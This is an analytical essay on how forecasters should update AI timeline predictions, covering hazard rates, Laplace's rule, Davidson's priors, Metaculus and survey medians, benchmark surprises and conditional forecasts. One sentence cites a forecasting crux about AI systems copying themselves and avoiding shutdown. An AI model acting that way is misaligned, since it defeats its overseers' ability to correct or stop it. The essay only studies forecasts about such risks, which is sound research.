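A forecast with a fixed deadline can fall many times in a row even if the forecaster makes no mistakes. The post *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* was prompted by a community forecast that fell almost every day, and a commenter on it gave the example of a ten-sided die. Someone rolls the die once a day for ten days, and the forecaster gives the probability that a zero comes up at least once. At the start this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The probability falls after each miss because there is one fewer roll left.

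| Misses so far | Chance of a zero by day ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 27% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

Before the first roll, her forecast has a 10% chance of rising to 100% and a 90% chance of falling to 61%. These average out at 65%, so she has no reason to lower her forecast in advance. But anyone who looks only at runs without a zero will see forecasts that only fall. Something similar happens with AI timelines, because people stop forecasting a milestone once it arrives.

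If the rolling continues indefinitely and we ask her how long the zero will take, she would say seven rolls, because she has a better than even chance of seeing one by then. After five misses she would still say seven more rolls, although her forecast of a zero by day ten has fallen from 65% to 41%.

### How the remaining wait can change

The die has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. For an AI milestone, the hazard rate might rise, for example because researchers are working through a known list of obstacles. Or the forecaster might not know the rate, in which case each year without the milestone is some evidence that the rate is lower than she thought.

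In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the daily chance was constant but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely to begin with. After N sunrises in N days, his rule of succession gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the next one. By the same rule, an event that has failed to happen n times in a row has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next attempt.

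This rule gives a 50% chance on the first attempt. In a more general version, the chance starts at 1/N and falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. The median wait is N − 1 attempts at the start and N + n − 1 after n failures, so each failure adds one attempt.

The table compares three forecasters who all start with a median wait of 20 years. The first uses a constant hazard rate of 3.4% a year. The second uses a rate that starts at zero and rises in proportion to the time elapsed. The third uses the generalised Laplace rule with N = 21.

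| Years without arrival | Remaining wait, constant rate | Remaining wait, rising rate | Remaining wait, unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 12 years | 30 years |
| 20 | 20 years | 8 years | 40 years |

All three median dates necessarily move later. With a constant rate, the date moves one year later for every year that passes, and with the unknown rate it moves two years later. A forecaster whose date moves later by more than one year per year may therefore be updating correctly.

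We can tell which pattern a forecaster has in mind by calculating hazard rates from her answers. On the invented curve, the chance of arrival between 2036 and 2040, given no arrival before 2036, is 20/80, or 25%. The same calculation gives 16% for the previous five years and 17% for the next five. Her hazard rate rises and then falls, so the remaining wait she forecasts could shrink for a while and then grow.

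### Sixty-four years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this approach to AGI, which he defines as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually taken as the start of AI research. Each year she hears only how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI doesn't exist yet. Davidson asks what probability she should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

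After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's original rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten years. The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. The figure for the first ten years is 83% with two-year attempts and 99% with one-month attempts.

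His own model has four inputs: the year in which the effort began, what counts as one attempt, the chance of success on the first attempt (1/N), and a number v that controls how quickly failures lower that chance. After n failures, the chance on the next attempt is

1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson mostly uses v = 1 and counts each calendar year as an attempt. He considers values of N from 100 to 1,000 reasonable, with 300 as his central estimate. He bases this on rough comparisons with other technologies that scientific fields have set out to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures, and acknowledges that the evidence is weak.

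With N = 300, the 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the long wait is a poor reason to dismiss AGI by 2036. Within this model, someone who gives it much less than 5% must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

The assumed start of the effort determines how many failures count. Davidson's results for AGI by 2036 show how much this matters:

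| Chance of success in the first year | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Each date has a rationale. Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around 2000, philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around 1650, and people have tried to automate parts of their work since ancient times. Choosing 2000 over 1956 matters to a forecaster who started at 1/50 but not to one who started at 1/1000, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from a few extra decades of failure.

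As Davidson points out, the last column is misleading because it counts a Bronze Age year the same as a year of modern research. When he weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts for only 139 to 220 modern years, and the 1/300 row then gives about 3%.

Measuring attempts by effort also raises the central estimate for the years ahead, from 4% to 8% if an attempt is a percentage increase in total researcher-years, and to 15% if it is a percentage increase in the computing power used to develop AI. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, so each year would contain more attempts. His overall estimate is 8%. It averages several versions and initially gives a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. Other inputs he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

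A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, called the model useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could tell us about later ones. Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of identical attempts, but argues that the model is still a reasonable way to spread probability over the total effort needed. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Their yearly chances of success were very different from the original model's in the early years, but within a factor of 2 after a few decades.

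A more serious limitation is that the model does not include evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson intends it as a starting point for forecasters to update with other evidence. If 2026 ends without AGI, the probability of AGI by 2036 in the 1/300 version with a 1956 start will have fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%. Someone who held that forecast in 2021 and now puts the probability at 10% must be relying on what she has learned about AI since then.

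### Always 20 years away

A common complaint about AI forecasts is that they always put human-level AI about 20 years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this with 95 predictions made since 1950, each reduced to a single date. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering among experts "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates.

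The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and that some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then redid the analysis with four groups and a slightly wider range of dates.

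| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The predictions cluster somewhat, but nearly two-thirds fall outside the range, and the AGI researchers and futurists account for much of the pattern.

"Always" also implies that the expected wait has stayed the same over time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that predictions made before and after 2000 gave about equally long waits. However, AI Impacts (2015) notes that most of these predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for a trend to show. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only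 1.6% of the time.

Even a constant predicted wait of 20 years in such data wouldn't show that anyone had updated badly. If one person says "20 years" in 1990 and another says it in 2010, neither has revised a forecast. The 15 failures are also weaker evidence of bad forecasting than 15 independent failures would be. All the predictions concern the same event, and because it hadn't happened, every prediction whose date had passed failed.

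A forecaster can coherently keep saying "20 years" for as long as the milestone fails to arrive if she is sure that the hazard rate (the chance of arrival each year, given that it hasn't happened yet) is constant and sure of its value. A 20-year median would then imply only a 1 in 8 chance of waiting at least 60 years. If she had any doubt about the rate, such a long wait should make her lower her estimate of it and expect a longer delay, unless encouraging news cancels the effect.

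A receding date is much harder to defend if the original forecast was narrow. Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster gave human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2010, 50% by 2020 and 95% by 2030. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2020, her original forecast implies a (95 − 50)/50 = 90% chance by 2030. If she instead makes every date 20 years later, with 5% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, she cuts her odds for 2030 by a factor of 171. She would need strong evidence for that, such as the failure of the research approach she was counting on. The lack of human-level AI by 2020 isn't enough, because the 90% already takes it into account.

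### From 2061 to 2060

In 2016, the combined ESPAI forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, 45 years away. With a constant hazard rate, the median wait would still have been 45 years in 2022, and the date would have moved to 2067. The organisers first reported the 2022 survey's date as 2059 and later as 2060. If the same people had answered both times, other evidence must have moved their forecast earlier.

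How far it pulled the date depends on the shape of the curve. With the unknown rate, the date would have slipped to 2073. With a rate that rose from zero in 2016, the date would have stayed at about 2061. The remaining difference of a year or two could easily come from surveying different researchers.

Even under the constant rate, modest evidence could account for the seven-year shift in the median. After six years without HLMI, the 2016 curve gives it a 44% chance of arriving by 2060. Raising that to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. This small update moves the median by seven years because the curve is so spread out that the probability rises slowly around its middle.

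The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the shift towards earlier dates across several forecasting methods as a meaningful signal. The signal is a little stronger than the size of the shift implies, because forecasters who had learned only that the milestone had not arrived should have moved their dates later.

### A median that moved 16 months in 11

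A shorter timeline shows the effect of non-arrival more clearly. In January 2020, the user Anthony (2020) posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on Metaculus. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system must, among other things, be able to solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It must also be able to explain how it works.

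| Forecast seen in | Median date | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 10 months |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the community's median forecast moved 16 months later. With a constant hazard rate, the wait would have stayed at 20 months and the median would have moved only 11 months later, to March 2028, so it looks as though the community had become more pessimistic about AI.

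But the August forecast also included quartiles, so we don't have to assume a constant rate. It gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Drawing straight lines between these points gives about a 36% chance by late July 2026. If we remove that 36%, the new median is the date at which the old curve reaches 68%, around July 2029. Non-arrival alone should therefore have made the median more than two years later. The community's actual median was August 2028, almost a year earlier, so taken at face value its forecast reflects mild evidence for earlier arrival, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

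That calculation treats the community as one person who understood the question in the same way throughout, but forecasters may have reread the criteria. Suppose one of them gave an 80% chance that a capable system would exist by April 2027 and assumed that someone would test it at once. If she then noticed that one system has to demonstrate everything, and put the chance of anyone carrying out and announcing such a test by then at 60%, her forecast would fall to 48%. Her median would move past April 2027 because she had corrected her understanding of the question, without updating on any evidence about AI.

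Metaculus's companion question about the first "general AI system" suggests that the later date for the weaker system didn't reflect general pessimism. From October 2025 to July 2026, the median for the weaker system moved later by ten months, while the median for general AI moved earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032. A forecaster who had become more sceptical about AI progress should have moved both dates later.

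By October 2026, the medians on Metaculus's question list had moved earlier, to September 2027 for the weaker system and November 2030 for general AI. Non-arrival can't explain either move. Assuming a constant hazard rate and July's median wait of 25 months, the chance of a weakly general system by September 2027 should have been about 25% in October. Raising it to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of about 3, a change in who was forecasting, or another change in how people read the criteria.

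The October forecast had a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, so the community had put a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have believed that a qualifying system already existed and that Metaculus had yet to recognise it, which would be coherent. Others may not have updated old entries. If we assume that no system had qualified and remove the past dates, the median moves from September 2027 to about October or November 2028.

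## How far a surprising result should move a timeline

After a year without the milestone, a forecaster can work out her new forecast from her old curve alone. She can't do this after a surprising test result, because the curve only covers when the milestone will arrive. She also has to judge how probable the result was if AI is progressing quickly and if it is progressing slowly. Two equally surprised experts may judge these probabilities differently, in which case they should move their timelines by different amounts.

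### From a result to a new forecast

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI system gets a very high score on a hard programming exam in 2026, and a forecaster wants to know how much this should change the probability of reaching a milestone by the end of 2035.

1. She names the rival hypotheses and gives each a weight: 20% for fast progress and 80% for slow progress.
2. She states how probable the result was under each: 30% if progress is fast and 3% if it is slow.
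3. She computes the new weights. Fast progress and the result together had a probability of 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, and slow progress and the result had 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024. The result therefore had a probability of 8.4%, and fast progress rises to 0.06/0.084 = 71%.
4. She carries the new weights to the long-run date. She gives the milestone a 50% chance by 2035 if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. Her old forecast was 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%, and her new one is 0.71 × 50% + 0.29 × 5% = 37%.

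She should write down the figures in step 2 before the result comes in, because once people know a result, they tend to overestimate how likely they had thought it was. If the year ends without a high score, the same steps lower her probability of fast progress to 15% and of the milestone to 12%. These changes are small because she thought a high score was unlikely.

Step 4 assumes that the result matters to her forecast only as evidence about which hypothesis is true. That assumption can fail because HLMI requires machines to do every task. A system that masters one of the harder tasks removes an obstacle, which is a reason to expect HLMI sooner even if she was already sure that progress was fast. She would then have to raise the 50% and the 5% as well.

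With only two hypotheses, no exam result can move her forecast above 50% or below 5%, because those are the forecasts she would make if she were certain of one hypothesis or the other. If further evidence makes 50% seem too low, she needs a third hypothesis, such as very fast progress, and she should have given it some weight from the start.

### The same surprise, different revisions

Now suppose she thought the high score equally likely in both cases, at 8.4%. The probability of fast progress and a high score together was then 0.2 × 0.084 = 0.0168, which is 20% of the total probability of a high score, 0.084. Her weight on fast progress therefore stays at 20% and her forecast stays at 14%, although the result surprised her exactly as much as before.

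| Chance of the result if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | Overall chance | New weight on fast progress | Milestone by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 8.4% | 71% | 37% |
| 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 20% | 14% |
| 2% | 10% | 8.4% | 5% | 7% |

The last row is unusual but not absurd. A forecaster might believe that companies train their systems for particular exams mainly when general progress has stalled and they need results to advertise.

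A missed forecast alone therefore doesn't determine the size or even the direction of the revision. Both depend on the values in the two columns on the left, which surveys almost never collect.

A more common view is that AI may be getting better at tests without getting much closer to general ability. Suppose a colleague adds this as a third hypothesis, giving 20% to fast progress in general, 20% to fast progress on tests only, and 60% to slow progress on both. He thinks the high score is 30% likely under either kind of fast progress and 3% likely under slow progress. He gives the milestone a 50% chance by 2035 if progress is fast in general and 5% otherwise, so he also starts at 14%. The high score should move him to 25% rather than 37%, because much of the probability that slow progress loses goes to fast progress on tests only.

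### What the panels missed

Forecasters have had surprises to learn from. In 2022, XPT participants forecast AI scores on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also forecast when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

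| Observed outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

General caution about technology doesn't explain these figures, since the same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

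LEAP's panellists were similarly surprised, but much sooner. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

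*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives an even higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast 23% for the end of 2026.

The jump looks smaller when counted in problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15. One reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that the four best earlier systems had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. Todd's 53% would be eight problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate on similar problems of about 15% to 58%. The median expert's forecast was still too low, but a careful forecaster would give this result less weight than the same score on 500 problems.

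In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the time horizons that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates for new models. A model's 80% horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes with 80% success. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

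The medians seem likely to be too low, though the question hasn't resolved and they would look accurate if no later system did much better. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean one doubling about every seven months, but METR recorded roughly one doubling within three weeks of the survey's opening. Todd forecast 6 hours and thinks his forecast is on track.

It can also be hard for a forecaster to tell whether she was wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the blog's author scores her own forecasts from January 2026. By early March, her forecast for METR's 50% horizon already seemed clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. During a run of news about AI proofs, she decided this prediction had been wrong, but when she looked more closely, she found the case more ambiguous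 than she had assumed.

### Forecasts that held up

AI progress has sometimes roughly matched forecasts rather than outpacing them. Respondents to the first ESPAI expected many of its milestones within a decade, so Grace and colleagues hoped the milestones would provide evidence about how reliable individual experts are. Levermore found that ten of the survey's 32 narrow tasks had been achieved by early 2023, while about nine had been expected by then.

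The forecasts also separated likely tasks from unlikely ones fairly well. The median respondent gave eight of the tasks at least a 50% chance, and four of those were achieved. Six of the 20 tasks given a chance between 10% and 49% were achieved, and none of the four given less than 10% were.

Individual tasks still produced surprises in both directions. Respondents had given AI a 50% chance of writing good Python code within ten years, but Levermore judged that it already could. They had also given it a 50% chance of beating humans at *Angry Birds* within four years, and it hadn't done so. AI had generally moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. These results gave forecasters little reason to shift probability between fast and slow overall progress, but good reason to revise which jobs they expected machines to take over first.

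Levermore's judgements were partly subjective, and he estimates that between 7 and 15 tasks had been achieved. His scoring also stops in early 2023, before the biggest surprises in mathematics. In 2016, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of proving and generating top theorems within 50 years.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The AI Digest, which organised the survey, recruited most of them through social media and a newsletter. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

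| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

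The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two tests. The large miss was on revenue, which forecasters underestimated partly because the question used an outdated baseline. Epoch estimates that a corrected baseline would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

Survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but their forecasts weren't more accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that people with short timelines understand AI better, and the benchmark results of 2025 are weak evidence for choosing between the two groups' timelines.

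Todd's review, published in October 2026, is less favourable to forecasters. In August 2025, he estimated that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Of Todd's own formal forecasts, three outcomes fell within his stated range, and progress on two was much faster than he had expected. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

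Todd's account of his errors fits the four steps well. In early 2025 he considered two hypotheses, that the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or that progress would fall back to the older, slower trend, and he often forecast a point halfway between them. The results were much more likely if the faster trend was continuing, so by the end of 2025 he had moved his forecasts towards it, and he says they then became more accurate. He had also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%, although the second is a doubling.

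In the most striking example in his review, the median respondent to the December 2024 ESPAI round thought AI would not solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof. This example is also the hardest to use, because the median doesn't show what chance respondents gave to 2026, and someone who gave 0.1% had far more to explain than someone who gave 10%. Todd, by contrast, had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

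### Four surprises or one?

If a forecaster misses on four benchmarks, she may have four pieces of evidence or something closer to one. The rule for two results A and B under a hypothesis H is

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A, H)

Multiplying separate likelihood ratios is correct only if, under each hypothesis, knowing A makes no difference to the probability of B.

The forecaster who went from 14% to 37% might then see the same AI system get a high score on a second programming exam. If she uses 30% and 3% again, she multiplies her odds by ten and ends at 48%. But a system that did well on one exam will probably do well on a similar one, even if general progress is slow. If she thinks that, given the first success, the second was 80% likely under fast progress and 60% likely under slow progress, the likelihood ratio is only 1.33 and she ends at 40%.

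XPT's four outcomes show how much the connection between outcomes can matter with real forecasts, if each group's figures are treated as one person's. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' figures would give all four together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000. If they were so closely connected that an olympiad gold never came without the other three, the chances would be 8.6% and 2.3%. Someone who began by trusting the two groups equally would end up 98% confident in the experts' view of AI progress if the outcomes were independent, and 79% confident if they were that closely connected.

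The second case is probably closer to the truth. Epoch observes that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together across AI systems, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability. MATH and the olympiad also both test mathematics. XPT's participants made all four forecasts in the same few months of 2022, so a single wrong assumption about language models could have made all four wrong.

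LEAP's miss on LiveCodeBench Pro adds more evidence than a miss on a fifth XPT question would have, because LEAP's panellists made their forecasts three years later and could have known about the earlier misses. Revenue also adds some evidence because, although better systems sell better, a company can't raise its revenue by training a model for an exam.

Even if the experts forecast benchmarks better, that would not show whose view of the distant future to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks, including risks from AI.

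### Asking before the result is in

All these comparisons require an outsider to guess what a result should have meant to the forecaster. Asking her is more direct. Before the exam, she gives her probability for the milestone by 2035 and her probability of a high score. She also gives two conditional forecasts, one for the milestone if the score is high and one if it isn't. After the exam, she gives her probability for the milestone again. If she has conditionalised and has learned nothing else, this new probability equals her conditional forecast for the result that occurred.

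| Forecast before the exam | Forecast if the score is high | Forecast after a high score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 37% | 37% | She followed her own plan |
| 14% | 37% | 16% | She underreacted by her own standard |
| 14% | 14% | 14% | She thought the exam uninformative and acted on it |
| 14% | 14% | 37% | Something else moved her, or she changed her mind about the exam |

The forecaster will usually have learned more than the exam result between the two surveys. If they are a year apart, a fall in AI investment could offset part of the result's effect on her forecast, and she would seem to have underreacted. Organisers can reduce this problem by repeating the survey within days of the result and asking what other news affected her answer. They can also use many unrelated results, so that other news is less likely to push every comparison in the same direction.

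Conditional questions are also easy to misread. "If an AI system wins olympiad gold, how likely is HLMI by 2035?" is about what a forecaster would believe after learning of the medal. She might instead consider what the medal would cause, decide it would cause nothing, and leave her forecast unchanged. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* draws the same distinction between conditional and causal questions. It also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasting systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. Some survey respondents probably have the same difficulty.

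The institute has carried out the first half of this test twice, using the risk of an AI catastrophe instead of a date as the long-run question. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The participants looked for "cruxes", events whose outcomes would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. For each event, they then forecast the probability of catastrophe if it happened and if it didn't.

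Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrations of how informative the better cruxes were, each using a crux with a 20% chance of happening.

| | Forecast now | If the crux happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

Both rows are coherent. For the sceptic, 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% gives 1%. If the crux happens, she is committed to multiplying her odds by about 3.5, and anyone can check in 2030 whether she did.

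One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Participants' own answers implied that settling this question would narrow the median pair of opponents' 22.7-percentage-point gap by only 1.2 points on average. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux for either group.

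That finding doesn't apply directly to timelines. The two groups agreed that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. They disagreed about what would follow. A benchmark result could bring someone's date for powerful AI forward by a decade without changing her forecast of catastrophe.

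For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, then used the interviews to write 75 questions about possible warning signs. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each sign was and how it would change their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind. A question scores low if she is almost certain the event won't happen, even if the event would change her mind completely.

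The scores are percentages of the maximum, which is the value of learning the answer to the extinction question itself. The best of the new questions, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a failed response to them, scored 6.34%. Popular questions from forecasting websites scored far lower. A well-known bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test scored 0.27%, and a question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only eight forecasters and they answered quickly, but they clearly didn't expect the answers to the most popular AI questions to change their minds about extinction.

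Nobody appears to have published the second half of the test. McCaslin and colleagues list it as future work, to begin when the questions start to resolve in 2030. Much of the material is already public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* files contain each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, and in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) anyone can forecast the extinction question alone and conditional on four of the most informative warning signs. To test timelines, an organiser would need to replace the extinction question with one about the date of HLMI or AGI, and make the forecasts conditional on results due within months.

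### Why experts may barely move

Long-run forecasts have often changed little even when short-run forecasts changed or proved wrong. *Forecasting AI Progress* found that researchers' forecasts for human-level machine intelligence stayed about the same between 2016 and 2019, although they came to expect nearer milestones noticeably sooner. Between 2025 and 2026, LEAP's repeat participants also made mostly small changes to their views of AI's long-run impact.

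One reading is that experts underreact. They might only double their odds after a result that should multiply them by ten, perhaps because they have defended a date in public or because they never connect this month's news with a forecast for 2050.

The other reading is that experts think benchmarks are weak evidence of general ability. Epoch contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how informative they think benchmarks are about the distance to human-level AI. If Erdil keeps his date after seeing a high score, he may still be updating correctly, using a likelihood ratio close to 1.

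Conditional forecasts given in advance can distinguish the two readings, but a survey that records only dates can't. Someone who thinks an exam is uninformative will give the same forecast whether the score is high or low. If her forecast is 14% and would stay at 14% after a high score, the rules of probability require it to stay at 14% after a low score too. Someone who dismisses every success but treats each failure as proof that AI is far away is therefore inconsistent.

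It also helps to ask a benchmark sceptic which results would change her forecast. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes comparing people's models of the world by asking everyone for the same long-run forecast conditional on many different events, then seeing which events change each person's forecast. The sceptic should be able to name something that would change hers, such as revenue, employment or an AI system running a research project for a month. If she names revenue above $25 billion in 2025 and doesn't change her date when it reaches $30.4 billion, her doubts about benchmarks don't justify keeping that date. If she names employment, the lack of large effects so far is a good reason to keep it.

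A forecaster who is unsure what benchmark scores mean for human-level AI can reasonably leave her timeline unchanged after a surprising result, but she should still correct her next benchmark forecasts, so those provide another check on her updating. In contests that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, forecasters underestimated scores on MATH and other tests by wide margins. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to forecast scores that were too low. At least on benchmarks, those superforecasters seem to have learned too little from their first miss. Nobody asked them for the conditional forecasts that would show whether they should also have moved their dates for human-level AI earlier.

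## Testing a series of revisions

Few forecasters have said in advance how a particular result would change their forecasts, but many have published several forecasts for the same event. Bayesian updating limits how a person's forecasts can move over time, so we can partly judge such a series without knowing what news prompted each change.

### Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's

The researcher in the first example gave the milestone a 5% chance of arriving by 2030. She thought there was a 19% chance that an AI system would pass the engineering test, which would raise her forecast to 25%, and an 81% chance that none would, which would lower it to 0.31%. Her expected forecast after the test was therefore 0.19 × 25% + 0.81 × 0.31% = 5%, the same as her forecast before it.

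The two figures agree whatever numbers she uses. Suppose E₁ to Eₙ are all the things she might learn, and exactly one of them will turn out to be true. If she plans to conditionalise, her expected new forecast for the milestone M is

P(E₁) × P(M | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × P(M | Eₙ)

Each product equals the probability that M and that piece of evidence both occur, by the definition of conditional probability. The products cover every way M can happen, so they add up to P(M). A sequence like this, whose expected next value given everything known so far equals its current value, is called a martingale.

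In their forecasting lecture *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt describe someone who predicts Friday's weather every Monday and Tuesday. If she always gives rain an 80% chance on Monday and 20% on Tuesday, she can't be calibrated on both days, because the share of rainy Fridays can't be both 80% and 20%. But she may be perfectly calibrated if she says 50% every Monday, then 60% on half of the Tuesdays and 40% on the other half.

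The expectation in the formula is the forecaster's own. If the researcher badly misjudged what a pass means, her forecasts may drift in one direction for years, and a better-informed colleague could have predicted this. If only the colleague could predict the drift, it shows that the researcher's beliefs about AI were wrong, whereas drift she could predict herself shows that her beliefs were incoherent.

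### Median dates are allowed to drift

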